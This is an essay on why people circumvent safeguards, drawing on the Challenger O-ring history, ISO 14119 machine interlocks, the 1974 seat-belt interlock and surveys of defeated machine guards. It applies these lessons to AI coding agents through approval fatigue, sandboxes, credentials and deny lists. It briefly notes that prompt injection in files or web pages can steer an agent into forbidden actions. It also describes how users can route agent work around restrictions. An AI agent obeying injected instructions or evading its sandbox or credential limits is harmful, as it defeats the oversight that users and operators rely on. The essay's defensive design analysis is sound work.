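# Designing AI safeguards that resist circumvention by their own users and operators

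## Why people get around the safeguards they work with

A safeguard is any device, rule or check meant to stop a system from causing harm. In factories, hospitals and software companies, the people who work with safeguards sometimes get around them, usually to work faster and seldom out of malice. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files. An agent can do damage quickly, so its makers add checks, which take users' time and attention.

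Until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user for approval before running a command or modifying a file. A developer using it to repair failing software might read the first few approval prompts closely and click through the next forty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" and the start-up flag that many tired users turn to, which disables every prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off in mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

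The developer here is the user, the person who gives the system its tasks. The operator is the organization or staff who deploy, configure and run the system, including the developer's employer and Anthropic's own employees when they run the agent in-house. On a personal laptop, one person is both user and operator. An override is a method the designers deliberately provided for proceeding despite a safeguard. A bypass defeats the safeguard by a means the designers did not intend for that purpose, and a workaround is a bypass that someone improvises to get legitimate work done.

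Product names do not follow these distinctions. Anthropic calls its no-prompt setting "bypassPermissions", but turning it on is an override. The designers built and documented the setting, and rules that forbid a particular action still block that action while it is on, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. The same product also allows a workaround that looks more innocent. Users can pre-approve commands they trust, and some approve everything run through the Python programming language, which in practice permits almost any command and so largely turns the prompts off. The classification also depends on where the no-prompt setting is used. It is a plain override on a sealed test machine but closer to a bypass on a laptop that holds the keys to a company's customer database, since Anthropic's engineers call it unsafe in most situations.

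### Three kinds of circumvention

The tired developer acted in good faith, as do most of the hospital staff whose workarounds researchers have studied. *Workarounds* (Deutsch, 2017) describes people who get around a real or perceived hindrance so they can deliver care, or deliver it more easily. Staff work around safety rules as they do other hindrances. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on these workarounds.

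Punishing a good-faith workaround leaves the obstacle in place for the next person on shift, so the remedy is to change the work. *Workarounds in Digital Health*, by Carrigan, Baysari and colleagues, recommends designing workflows better and having organizations adopt the adaptations that turn out to be useful. At the software company Gusto, engineers using Claude Code were drifting towards switching off permission checks entirely, so the company adopted a mode in which an automated classifier reviews each action and interrupts people far less. This example comes from an Anthropic customer story that doesn't report how many engineers skipped the checks before or after the change. It illustrates the reasoning but does not establish that the change reduced circumvention.

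Workarounds spread within teams. *The Social Construction of Workarounds* (2018) found that coworkers and group norms shape them, and a team can end up with what the paper calls a workaround climate. The problem is then normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own rules because nothing bad has followed yet. An easier workflow will not fix this, because the members no longer see that they are departing from the rules. Someone has to compare current practice with the original standard, and that person needs enough independence to avoid treating the team's recent practice as the standard.

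The third kind is deliberate misconduct, in which someone knows the rule, understands what it protects, and breaks it anyway for gain. In the early theory that sociologist Diane Vaughan summarizes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), organizations come to do this when competition and scarcity create pressure to break rules, the organization's structure creates the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter violations. Deterrence and detection make sense against a person who is weighing the chance of being caught, but they do much less against a team that believes it is following the rules.

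All three can look alike after an accident, because an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI and advises starting from the assumption that people acted in good faith on the information they had. Vaughan came to a similar view while studying a case she had chosen as an example of misconduct.

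### How a departure becomes the new standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas through. The official inquiry, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, described an agency under schedule pressure whose managers launched over the objections of engineers. Vaughan started her research from that account. In the thirteenth month, she checked three of the most controversial "rule violations" against NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. She then reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 and found the same sequence repeated across launches.

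The space shuttle's designers assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found the first anomaly, an O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inch.

People who get around a safeguard then justify doing so. When O-ring erosion turned up again in February 1984, Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's boosters, relied on a calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still sealed. In its problem report, NASA concluded that the damage was no constraint on future launches. Engineers had gone from asking why gas was reaching the ring at all to asking how much of the ring could burn.

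The next step is a safe outcome. The next shuttle flew in April 1984, suffered more erosion and came home, and its return was taken as evidence for the analysis. Erosion within the predicted limit was now taken as a sign that the joint was behaving as expected, and the next anomaly would have to be worse than that before anyone treated it as a warning.

In January 1985, on the coldest shuttle launch to that date, at 53°F, soot blew past a primary O-ring and heat marked a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol, which made the boosters, judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". In April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which formally flags a safety problem, but then waived it for every flight that followed,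 including Challenger's last.

The shuttle engineers concluded that the pre-flight leak check had used too little air pressure, so the putty packed into the joint could hide an O-ring that was not sealing. They raised the pressure, but this blew holes in the putty that gave hot gas a path to the rings. As the pressure used to check the nozzle joints went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent, by the Commission's figures. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol testified that they had known of the connection. Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F. In bench tests the year before, an O-ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes.

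In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that so many competent people missed the danger because of how the evidence reached them. A flight with damage would be followed by several without it, so the signals were mixed. An alarming incident would have some unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur, which made it a weak signal. Damage that occurred often came to be seen as routine. Information was also lost as it moved up through NASA's pre-launch review. Vaughan recounts that day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hid the danger without anyone having to conceal it.

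Almost everything NASA did here was an override rather than a bypass. Each waiver was signed and recorded after an extra review. Drift can happen entirely through overrides that the designers allowed, and complete paperwork doesn't prove that it has stopped.

Some evidence counts against Vaughan's verdict of "mistake, not misconduct". The Commission found that the upper levels of the program never learned of the launch constraint, although NASA's own reporting rules required that they be told. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo of July 1985 of a "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan reads "catastrophe" as a bureaucratic category that NASA assigned to more than 700 shuttle parts. But that reading doesn't explain why Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", and when he read her manuscript he complained that she made the engineers "sound like puppets".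 His memo suggests that at least one insider had stopped accepting the group's baseline by the summer before the accident.

NASA repeated the cycle with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. When a big piece of foam struck a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses and let the deadline for a fix slip past Columbia's flight. The report is weaker corroboration than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Better evidence is that the managers responsible for the Challenger decisions were transferred or retired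 early, as Vaughan notes, and seventeen years later different people made the same kind of decision. Replacing managers is a remedy for misconduct, so one would expect it to fail in a case of drift.

### Pressure from cost and workload

Vaughan's sequence explains how a group persuades itself to accept a new standard, but not why the new standard is nearly always less safe. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

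Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will bear if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident. Workers have a good deal of freedom inside the space because no instruction settles every detail, and they constantly try small variations in how they do things. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But they don't stay random, because management pushes for efficiency, away from the economic boundary, and workers drift towards less effort, away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move practice towards the third boundary without anyone choosing to be unsafe.

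Extra layers of protection can make it harder to notice that safeguards are gradually weakening. When several defenses guard against the same accident, a person who gets around one sees no consequence because the others still hold. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses tend to decay over time under cost pressure, and that how far one worker can safely go depends on which defenses others have already weakened. He traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices different people made about cargo loads, passenger numbers, harbor design and docking under time pressure. Each choice made sense within its own department, but nobody in those departments could see all the choices together.

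The developer with the approval prompts fits this pattern closely. Every prompt takes effort, the employer wants the software finished, and nothing on the screen shows how close the next command is to causing a disaster. Rasmussen doubted two common responses, widening the safety margin and running safety campaigns. People will probably adapt to a wider margin until they have used it up, and a campaign counters the pressure only while it continues. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practice coping there.

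Rasmussen's model is a diagram with no measured axes, and the disasters he cites for it, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, are all cases in which the drift ended badly. Vaughan's shuttle studies have the same limitation. We can't learn from either how often a group drifts, then notices and corrects itself, or how often it settles into a safe practice that departs from the rulebook. Rasmussen held that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and he pointed out that civil servants can strike just by starting to follow them that way.

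### The same drift in AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger writes about agents built on language models, whose output is probabilistic and which an attacker can manipulate through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. He argues that companies know this and still let such output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he says, they lower their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time", and they take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

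Rehberger observes that vendors ship agents that act on untrusted text. He infers, without measuring either, that oversight has loosened over time and that it loosened because earlier runs went well. A company might equally drop a check because a competitor did, or because the models had become more reliable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records from the same teams over many months, showing what they permitted, what happened next and what they permitted after that. Vaughan had well over 100,000 pages of such records for NASA.

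The analogy is also loose in two respects. The AI case looks worse because NASA's engineers at least tested a ring with more simulated erosion than they expected to see, whereas a developer who turns off the prompts after a quiet week has tested nothing. A quiet week is poor evidence where an adversary is involved, since it may only mean that nobody has attacked yet. The theory also fits the AI case less well, because the shuttle's baseline moved through formal reviews and signed acceptances, whereas a person clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time has probably not revised any belief about risk. Rasmussen's pull towards least effort explains that click well enough without a change in the group's standards.

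People who design and study safeguards disagree about what would make one hold under these pressures. Some would make the unsafe action impossible, so that no click or flag can allow it. Others would remove the reason to get around the check by making the safe way of working the easiest one. Supporters of the two-person rule would require a second authorized person to agree before a dangerous action can happen. Others rely on tamper-evident logs, which let people detect any later change to an entry. Still others would monitor the override rate, the share of a safeguard's interventions that people override, for early signs that the safeguard is failing. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, rely on the organization to keep its own rules.

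## The case for making the unsafe action impossible

A sign on a machine guard that reads "switch off before opening" protects a worker who remembers it and is willing to lose a minute. The pressures Rasmussen described, towards lower cost and less effort, reduce that willingness with every shift. An engineer can avoid depending on memory or goodwill by wiring the guard to the motor, so that opening it cuts the power and stops the blade even if the worker is tired, new or in a hurry.

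Another argument for making the unsafe action impossible is that standards drift. NASA's managers could sign one waiver after another because people can reinterpret written launch rules. A switch that breaks a motor's circuit stops the motor however anyone interprets the rules. A worker can still bypass the switch, but only by doing something deliberate, such as unscrewing a part, which leaves evidence an inspector can find. A careless click on an approval prompt leaves no such evidence, because afterwards it looks the same as a careful one.

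### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

A forcing function is a design feature that prevents the next step until a required condition is met, such as a car that won't start without its key. Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), treats it as the extreme case of a physical constraint. Physical constraints need no special training because they rely on the properties of the object rather than the person's knowledge.

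Norman takes three kinds of forcing function from safety engineering. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. Opening the door of a microwave oven disconnects the power, so nobody can reach in while it is running. A lock-in keeps an operation going until the person has finished it properly, as when a word processor won't close until the user saves the document or chooses not to. A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. In American public buildings, for example, a gate on the ground-floor landing stops people fleeing a fire from continuing down into the basement.

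Norman found the lock-in so convenient that he stopped saving his files first and now just quits the program and answers the message. By contrast, some operators defeated the dead man's switch, which stops a train or a lawn mower when the operator lets go, by tying the control down or putting a weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that need medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to queries. Norman warns that many people will deliberately disable a forcing function that is a nuisance in normal use. He admires the stairwell gate because it makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but doesn't get in the way so much that they prop it open.

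Blocks also go wrong when the designer forgets a legitimate task. Norman once gave a talk in a room whose controls had a single setting for showing slides, with the lights fixed low. When he turned the lights up to see the audience during a question, this cancelled the whole setting, so the screen rose into the ceiling and the projector went off. Nobody was in danger, but on a factory machine the same omission would give a worker a reason to bypass the guard.

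### How machine builders design an interlock

Machine builders have a detailed standard for safeguards that people will try to get around. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 14119, covers interlocks on machine guards. European standards bodies adopted its text unchanged in 2025, according to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

ISO defines "defeat" narrowly, as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. These objects include coins, adhesive tape, wire, untracked spare keys and the ordinary tools of the job. Calling an unsafe action "impossible" in this field therefore means only that a worker can't do it with what is lying around. The definition doesn't cover someone with special equipment and plenty of time.

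The standard sorts interlocks into five types. In the first four, a switch detects whether the guard is closed by sensing an actuator, a part that is usually on the guard. A coded actuator has a shape, magnetism or radio signal that matches a particular switch.

| Type | How the device detects the guard | Actuator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact | Uncoded | Hinge switch |
| 2 | Mechanical contact | Coded | Shaped metal tongue that fits a slot in the switch |
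| 3 | No contact | Uncoded | Proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact | Coded | Radio-frequency (RFID) tag |
| 5 | Transfer of a trapped key | Key | Door lock paired with a key-operated power switch |

Coding matters because an uncoded proximity switch may respond to any suitable piece of metal. ISO calls coding low-level if there are up to 9 variations, medium-level if there are 10 to 1,000, and high-level if there are more than 1,000. Collier (2013), in *EN ISO 14119:2013, the standard for guard interlocking devices*, puts simple magnetic switches at the low level and uniquely coded RFID tags at the high level. Unique pairing matters because some RFID switches accept any compatible tag, so a worker could order a spare tag.

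Trapped keys enforce a sequence without electronics at the gate. A worker turns off the machine with a key, and only then can the key come out of the power switch. The same key opens the gate and stays trapped in the gate's lock while the gate is open, so nobody can use it to restart the machine. In some systems the worker also carries a second, "personnel" key inside, and the machine can't start until that key is back in its lock. *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025) describes how the new edition brought these systems into the main standard as Type 5. The systems depend on having no stray duplicate keys, so the edition also has rules on reproducing keys.

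A designer could stop at stronger coding and better screws, but under the standard that work comes last. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells interlocks, sets out the order for the second edition:

1. The designer applies basic measures, such as arranging and fastening the switch properly.
2. The designer asks whether anyone would have a reason to defeat the device. If not, the work is done.
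3. If there is a reason, the designer tries to remove it by changing the machine or adding special modes for setting up, changing tools, finding faults and maintenance.
4. If a reason still remains, the designer makes the device harder to defeat.

For the second step, the standard includes an assessment method developed by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web application based on that method, estimates the incentive to defeat a device from the benefits a worker would get. For the third step, a typical solution is a mode that lets a worker set up the machine with the guard open, but only at reduced speed and while holding down an enabling control.

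ISO has moved towards this view. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to the first edition, already attributed defeat mainly to shortcomings in machine design, but was still titled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities". The matching heading in 2024 is "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", though about five of the seven pages under it deal with making defeat harder. Fortress Safety objected to this emphasis while the new edition was in draft, warning that the problem moves elsewhere when designers only make a device harder to defeat.

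The measures in the last step range from hiding the switch to welding the actuator in place. Görnemann (2016), in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, describes another, for guards that an electromagnet holds shut. A strong enough pull opens these guards without breaking anything, so the standard requires a delay, for instance ten minutes, before the machine can run again. Workers can still force the guard, but doing so takes as long as repairing a broken lock and no longer saves them time.

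Such measures work only if the people who build and sell the machine apply them. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) reports that switch makers supply single-use screws to fix the actuator, but machine builders usually don't use them, so an operator can unscrew the part from the door. DGUV also tells manufacturers never to deliver a machine with a spare actuator. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, a checklist from DGUV's research institute, concedes that design alone can't always stop people from defeating these devices. A machine may run for 20 years or more, and in that time even a very minor obstruction may lead someone to disable the device.

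### How a control system can reveal a defeated switch

When someone tapes a spare actuator to a guard switch, the switch signals all day that the guard is closed, even when it is open. ISO pointed out in 2007 that the signal from a defeated circuit stops changing, and a control system can check for that.

The simplest check is a start-up test. After power-up, the machine stays off until the worker has opened and closed the guard, as in the safety module that ManualsLib's *Startup Test* describes. If a taped actuator keeps the signal constant, the machine won't start. In *How to prevent operator bypass*, Dearden suggests running the test at the start of every shift. He acknowledges that the worker can put the actuator back for the test and tape it up again afterwards. Dearden, who runs the British arm of a company that makes these switches, calls the tests "surprisingly effective" at discouraging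 this but gives no figures.

DGUV recommends a plausibility check while the machine is working, in which the control system compares the state of each safety switch with the stage the process has reached. Suppose a worker has to open a door to load every new part. If the machine has finished forty parts since morning and the door switch has signaled "closed" throughout, somebody has defeated the switch or it has failed. Restoring the actuator briefly at the start of the shift won't get past this check, because the control system keeps comparing the signal with the process.

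Some guards open so rarely that neither method has much to compare. For these, the 2013 edition calls for manual tests to catch faults that build up unnoticed. The tests are monthly where the safety function needs the highest reliability and yearly at the next level down. Görnemann advises designing the tests so that the machine can restart only after it passes.

Users can also weaken a monitoring system without meaning to. Collier describes an example of what engineers call fault masking. A row of guards is wired to one safety relay, and a contact in one switch has failed. The relay detects the fault and keeps the machine from restarting. While trying to find the problem, the operator opens and closes the neighboring guards, and a healthy switch clears the fault from the relay. The machine starts again with the contact still broken, and one more fault will remove the protection altogether.

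### Interlocks for AI agents

An instruction to an AI agent is like a warning sign on a machine guard. A user can tell an agent never to touch the customer database, and the model will usually comply, but prompt injection can steer it into doing so anyway. An interlock has to sit outside the model, in software that blocks certain commands regardless of the model's input. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a classifier that judges each action and can misjudge one, so it is not an interlock in this sense.

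A sandbox restricts an agent to certain folders and network addresses. If the agent tries to write anywhere else, the operating system blocks it without showing an approval prompt that a tired user might click. To get around this, the user would have to run the agent outside the sandbox or expand what it can reach from inside, and people who control their own computers can usually do either. They will be tempted to if the sandbox blocks access they need for their work, just as a factory worker is tempted to remove a machine guard that blocks the view.

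Operators can also limit an agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys it uses to access other systems. A credential might allow the agent only to read one database for an hour. An attempt to delete records then fails at the database, which often runs on a machine the user doesn't control. To get around this, the user would have to give the agent a more powerful credential, most likely their own. That credential is the equivalent of the spare actuator, and DGUV's advice about spares also applies to it, so a company can avoid leaving powerful credentials where its developers' agents can use them.

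Some agents, including Claude Code, have lists of actions that no one can approve through a prompt. To get around such a list, a user would have to change it or have the agent reach the same result with an unlisted action. The second route is a weakness because there are many ways to delete a file, for example, and the list covers only those its author thought of. A sandbox or a limited credential is stronger because it restricts what the agent can reach, whatever command the agent runs.

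Users could undo most of these restrictions by editing the agent's settings, so a company can keep the settings where only an administrator can change them. DGUV similarly advises protecting a machine's safety settings with a password. To get around the restrictions, a user would then need an administrator's rights or help, or could move the work to a different agent on a personal laptop. Moving the work is probably easiest, and it fits Fortress Safety's warning about problems that move elsewhere, because the company's agent stays safe while the risky work continues on a machine that nobody monitors.

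These blocks hold firmly only when someone other than the user controls their removal. A developer working alone on a laptop can remove any block on it. The block still helps somewhat, because removing it takes a deliberate step, while approving a prompt does not.

It is harder to block a dangerous action that is sometimes part of the job. A guard switch only has to detect whether a door is open, but deleting a table of customer records may be a disaster or exactly what the user was supposed to do, and a permission that allows one allows the other. Blocking the action altogether can also cause harm. Researchers ended one hospital trial of a hard stop, a software block that the person at the screen cannot dismiss alone, because it delayed patients' treatment. Where a locked machine guard could shut someone in, ISO provides for escape and emergency releases, which are overrides.

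### The car that would not start

In 1973 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed an ignition interlock on the general public. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that the agency had been planning to require automatic protection, mainly air bags, and required the interlock on all cars as an interim measure when it became clear that this protection would be late.

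The interlock replaced a reminder system that drivers could easily silence for good by leaving the belt buckled or pulled out. The new system used what Automobile and American Life (2026) calls sequential logic, which required the belt to be buckled after someone sat down, so leaving it permanently buckled no longer worked. This was in effect a plausibility check, decades before DGUV recommended one for factory machines.

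The seat belt interlock was badly executed. Carmakers had about six months' notice, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The sensor in the passenger seat could mistake a bag of groceries for a person and keep the car from starting. The designers provided an override button to start the car when the interlock malfunctioned, but the button sometimes failed too. Many drivers bypassed the interlock, which in some cars they could do by unplugging a connector.

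Belt use nevertheless rose steeply. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* cites a study in which 7 percent of drivers in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer, wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 48 percent in 1974 cars. It adds that 52 percent of drivers seem to have defeated the system. That figure is probably just the share of drivers not wearing belts, some of whom may have buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled.

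Congress received many complaints, and in 1974 it barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks and allowed drivers and dealers to remove those already installed. The ban was still in force thirty years later, when Congress asked the National Academies to study technologies for increasing seat belt use.

Advocates of the interlock reply that the principle was sound and that the device failed because it was a nuisance. A commentator at The Detroit Bureau calls it "a good idea whose time simply had not come" and blames Congress above all for abandoning it. On this view, proper field trials and a seat sensor that could tell groceries from a passenger would have saved it. The belt figures partly support this argument, since even a crude, unreliable device coincided with a rise of 41 percentage points in belt use.

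But better sensors would have removed only part of the nuisance. If 93 percent of drivers in 1973 cars were not wearing both belts, the interlock blocked something most of them did on every trip, and a flawless version would have blocked it more reliably. A microwave's interlock causes no such resentment because hardly anyone wants to run the oven with the door open. No car on the 1974 market had a well-made seat-belt interlock, so we can't tell how much of the anger came from faulty sensors and how much from being forced to buckle up. Drivers also got the rule repealed by complaining to the people who made it, a remedy few machine operators have.

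## The case for making the safe way the easiest way

A driver in 1974 could unplug the seat belt interlock once and never deal with it again, while obeying it took a few seconds on every trip. Proponents of making the safe way the easiest way argue that people bypass a safeguard when it burdens them more than it seems to help them, so designers should change that balance before adding stronger locks. ISO 14119 already sets this order for machine guards.

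### What a bypass saves and what it risks

A simple inequality expresses the idea. A person has a reason to bypass a safeguard when

*S* > *p* × *F* + *q* × *H*

Here *S* is the effort the bypass saves, *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes the person, and *F* is how bad the punishment would be. *q* is the chance that the bypass injures the person, and *H* is how bad the injury would be. All five are the person's own estimates, and *S*, *F* and *H* can be measured in hours of work.

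Suppose a machine guard takes 30 seconds to use properly and a worker has to use it 40 times a day. That comes to 20 minutes a day, or about 73 hours in a year of 220 working days. Suppose the worker sees a 5 percent chance each year of being caught and punished for bypassing the guard, and would work 100 unpaid hours to avoid the punishment. That is an expected loss of 5 hours. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that the worker would give 10,000 hours to avoid adds another 10. On these invented figures, bypassing the guard saves the worker 73 hours a year, against an expected loss of 15.

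| Change | Hours a bypass saves per year | Expected personal cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 73 | 15 |
| Using the guard takes 5 seconds instead of 30 | 12 | 15 |
| The chance of punishment rises from 5% to 65% | 73 | 75 |
| The penalty rises from 100 to 1,300 hours | 73 | 75 |

Making the guard faster means bypassing it is no longer worth the trouble. Achieving the same result through detection alone would require making detection 13 times as likely, and achieving it through penalties alone would require a penalty equal to about nine months' work. Quadrupling both would also be enough, because the deterrent depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. For the same reason, even a severe penalty has no effect where nobody enforces it.

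Making a bypass harder usually gives the worker extra work only once. If a better-hidden switch takes an hour to defeat, the bypass saves that much time within three days. A control system that keeps checking the switch works better because the worker has to repeat the bypass.

Hardly any workers do this calculation at their machines, and habit or the example of coworkers can outweigh it. The inequality also counts harm to other people only to the extent that the worker cares about them. Bypassing a guard can therefore benefit the worker who does it while seriously endangering a colleague who doesn't know the guard is disabled.

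### How often workers defeat machine guards

German accident insurers have twice asked safety experts how common it is for workers to defeat the protective devices on machines. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report on 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies. On average, the experts estimated that workers had defeated 37 percent of protective devices, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily.

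The press release on DGUV's website applies the 37 percent to machines, but the researchers' own table counts protective equipment, so the figure is better read as a share of devices. The difference matters because a machine can have several guards, and defeating one is enough to make it dangerous.

Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire on 202 defeated devices they found in workshops, and asked the operators what they gained by defeating them. Poor visibility of the work was a major reason. Some machines couldn't run in certain modes or be maintained unless someone defeated a guard. Defeating it also sped up the work and often brought no penalty, and operators rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. In terms of the inequality, the saving was large, the chance of punishment was small and the operators probably underestimated the chance of injury. Most of the machines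 were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so replacing old equipment would not have solved the problem.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports 839 people's answers to a shorter survey that IFA, DGUV's research institute, ran from 2020 to 2022. Most of the 839 were safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, temporarily on 17.2 percent and permanently on 10 percent. When asked which tasks most often led to this, 63.3 percent named finding and clearing faults, 52.1 percent named setup and 51.1 percent named repair. All of these tasks often require a worker to watch the machine move at close range.

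The type of safeguard also mattered. 45.4 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance. We would expect this difference if workers defeat safeguards because they get in the way, although a light barrier may also be harder to defeat than a door switch.

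In 50.7 percent of answers, a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 33 percent, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. The accident rate was 36.8 percent where superiors tolerated it and 17.9 percent elsewhere. Tolerance removes the expected penalty, so the model predicts a gap here as well. But company size may explain part of the gap, because managers in firms with fewer than 50 employees were more likely to know, and those firms also had more defeated machines.

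The two surveys' figures, 37 and 27.2 percent, do not establish a decline. Both are experts' estimates, and IFA recruited many respondents through trade fairs and social media. The 2006 survey counted devices in metalworking, while the later one counted machines in all sectors. In wood and metal companies, the closest match, the later estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. Most respondents believed that the practice had become rarer over ten years, but this is also an impression.

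The respondents also gave the cost model less support than its advocates might expect. When IFA asked what prevents people from defeating safeguards, 72.4 percent chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine or controls that detect a defeated switch. A clear commitment by management was chosen by 66.9 percent, and safeguards that are harder to defeat by 53.5 percent. Only 41.5 percent chose safeguards that are easier to operate, and 29.3 percent chose machines that need less maintenance. Few respondents run the machines, though, and safety staff may well underrate the 20 minutes a day because they don't lose that time themselves.

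### Finding the incentive task by task

*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* gives more detail on what machine operators gain. The study, done for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, looked at computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program. Managers, supervisors and operators all felt that defeating the interlocks was the norm. The sample was small, and HSE warns that the findings may not hold for British engineering as a whole.

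The operators' reasons for defeating interlocks are more useful than the estimate of how often it happens. Jeremy Procter, who runs a company that makes guards, sets them out in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*. Operators complained that they couldn't see well enough to set up the machine or test a new program, partly because metal chips (swarf) soon marked the clear panels. Large workpieces didn't fit behind the guard. Some operators wanted to clear swarf without stopping the machine, or to smooth the edges of one part of a workpiece while the machine cut another part.

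Experienced operators knew the hazards but trusted their skill to protect them, and they thought warning signs were useful only for apprentices. Adding more signs would therefore do little for them, while a better window would do more.

Assessors can use IFA's assessment matrix to consider complaints like these in a design review. They fill in one matrix for each protective device, with a row for every task. The columns show whether the task is permitted in each of the machine's operating modes and whether it is possible without defeating the device. Further columns list the benefits of defeating it. Pilz (2020), a maker of safety devices, reproduces a version with eleven benefits, including speed, visibility and less walking. The following table applies the main tasks in that version to the guard door of an imaginary milling machine.

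| Task | What the worker gains by defeating the guard | A change that would reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operation | A closer view of the first movements | A slow mode with the door open |
| Program test | A clear view of the cutting tool | A larger window that resists scratches |
| Setup and tool change | Precision and freedom to move | A slow mode with a control the worker must hold down |
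| Machining | Room for large workpieces | A deeper enclosure |
| Swarf removal | No interruption | A conveyor that carries chips away |
| Changing the workpiece | Speed and less effort | A powered door |
| Finding faults | Seeing and hearing the fault | A protected camera and a slow mode |
| Spot checks | No interruption | A chute that delivers samples outside |
| Measuring and fine-tuning | Higher precision | A measuring probe inside the machine |

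According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), even the smallest benefit from defeating a safety device indicates an incentive to do so. The assessor also asks whether the available mode permits each necessary task and whether the worker can do it without defeating the guard. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, however the assessor ranks the benefits. DGUV adds that nobody should put a machine into service if it creates a high incentive to defeat its safeguards. That makes the bypass a design fault for the manufacturer and employer to correct, though an accident report might have blamed the operator.

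A guard that causes no trouble in one task can frustrate workers in another. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial in four companies of a tool that lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard. At one company, a conveyor stood inside an enclosure with an interlocking key. The assessors rated the probability of a bypass as high when workers had to clear a jam, but moderate during weekly cleaning and preventive maintenance. Safety practitioners were asked whether such ratings seemed accurate, but counting the guards that workers actually bypassed would have been a stronger test.

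### The compliance budget

An assessor who reviews safeguards one at a time can miss their combined burden. An employee who has dealt with five security checks in one morning may have no patience for a sixth, even if it takes only a few seconds. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) builds a theory of workplace computer security around this problem.

"The Compliance Budget" (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) is based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. They would put up with some effort for the company's sake, but complied less once the effort passed a limit. The researchers called this limit the compliance budget and argued that a company should manage it like a financial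 budget.

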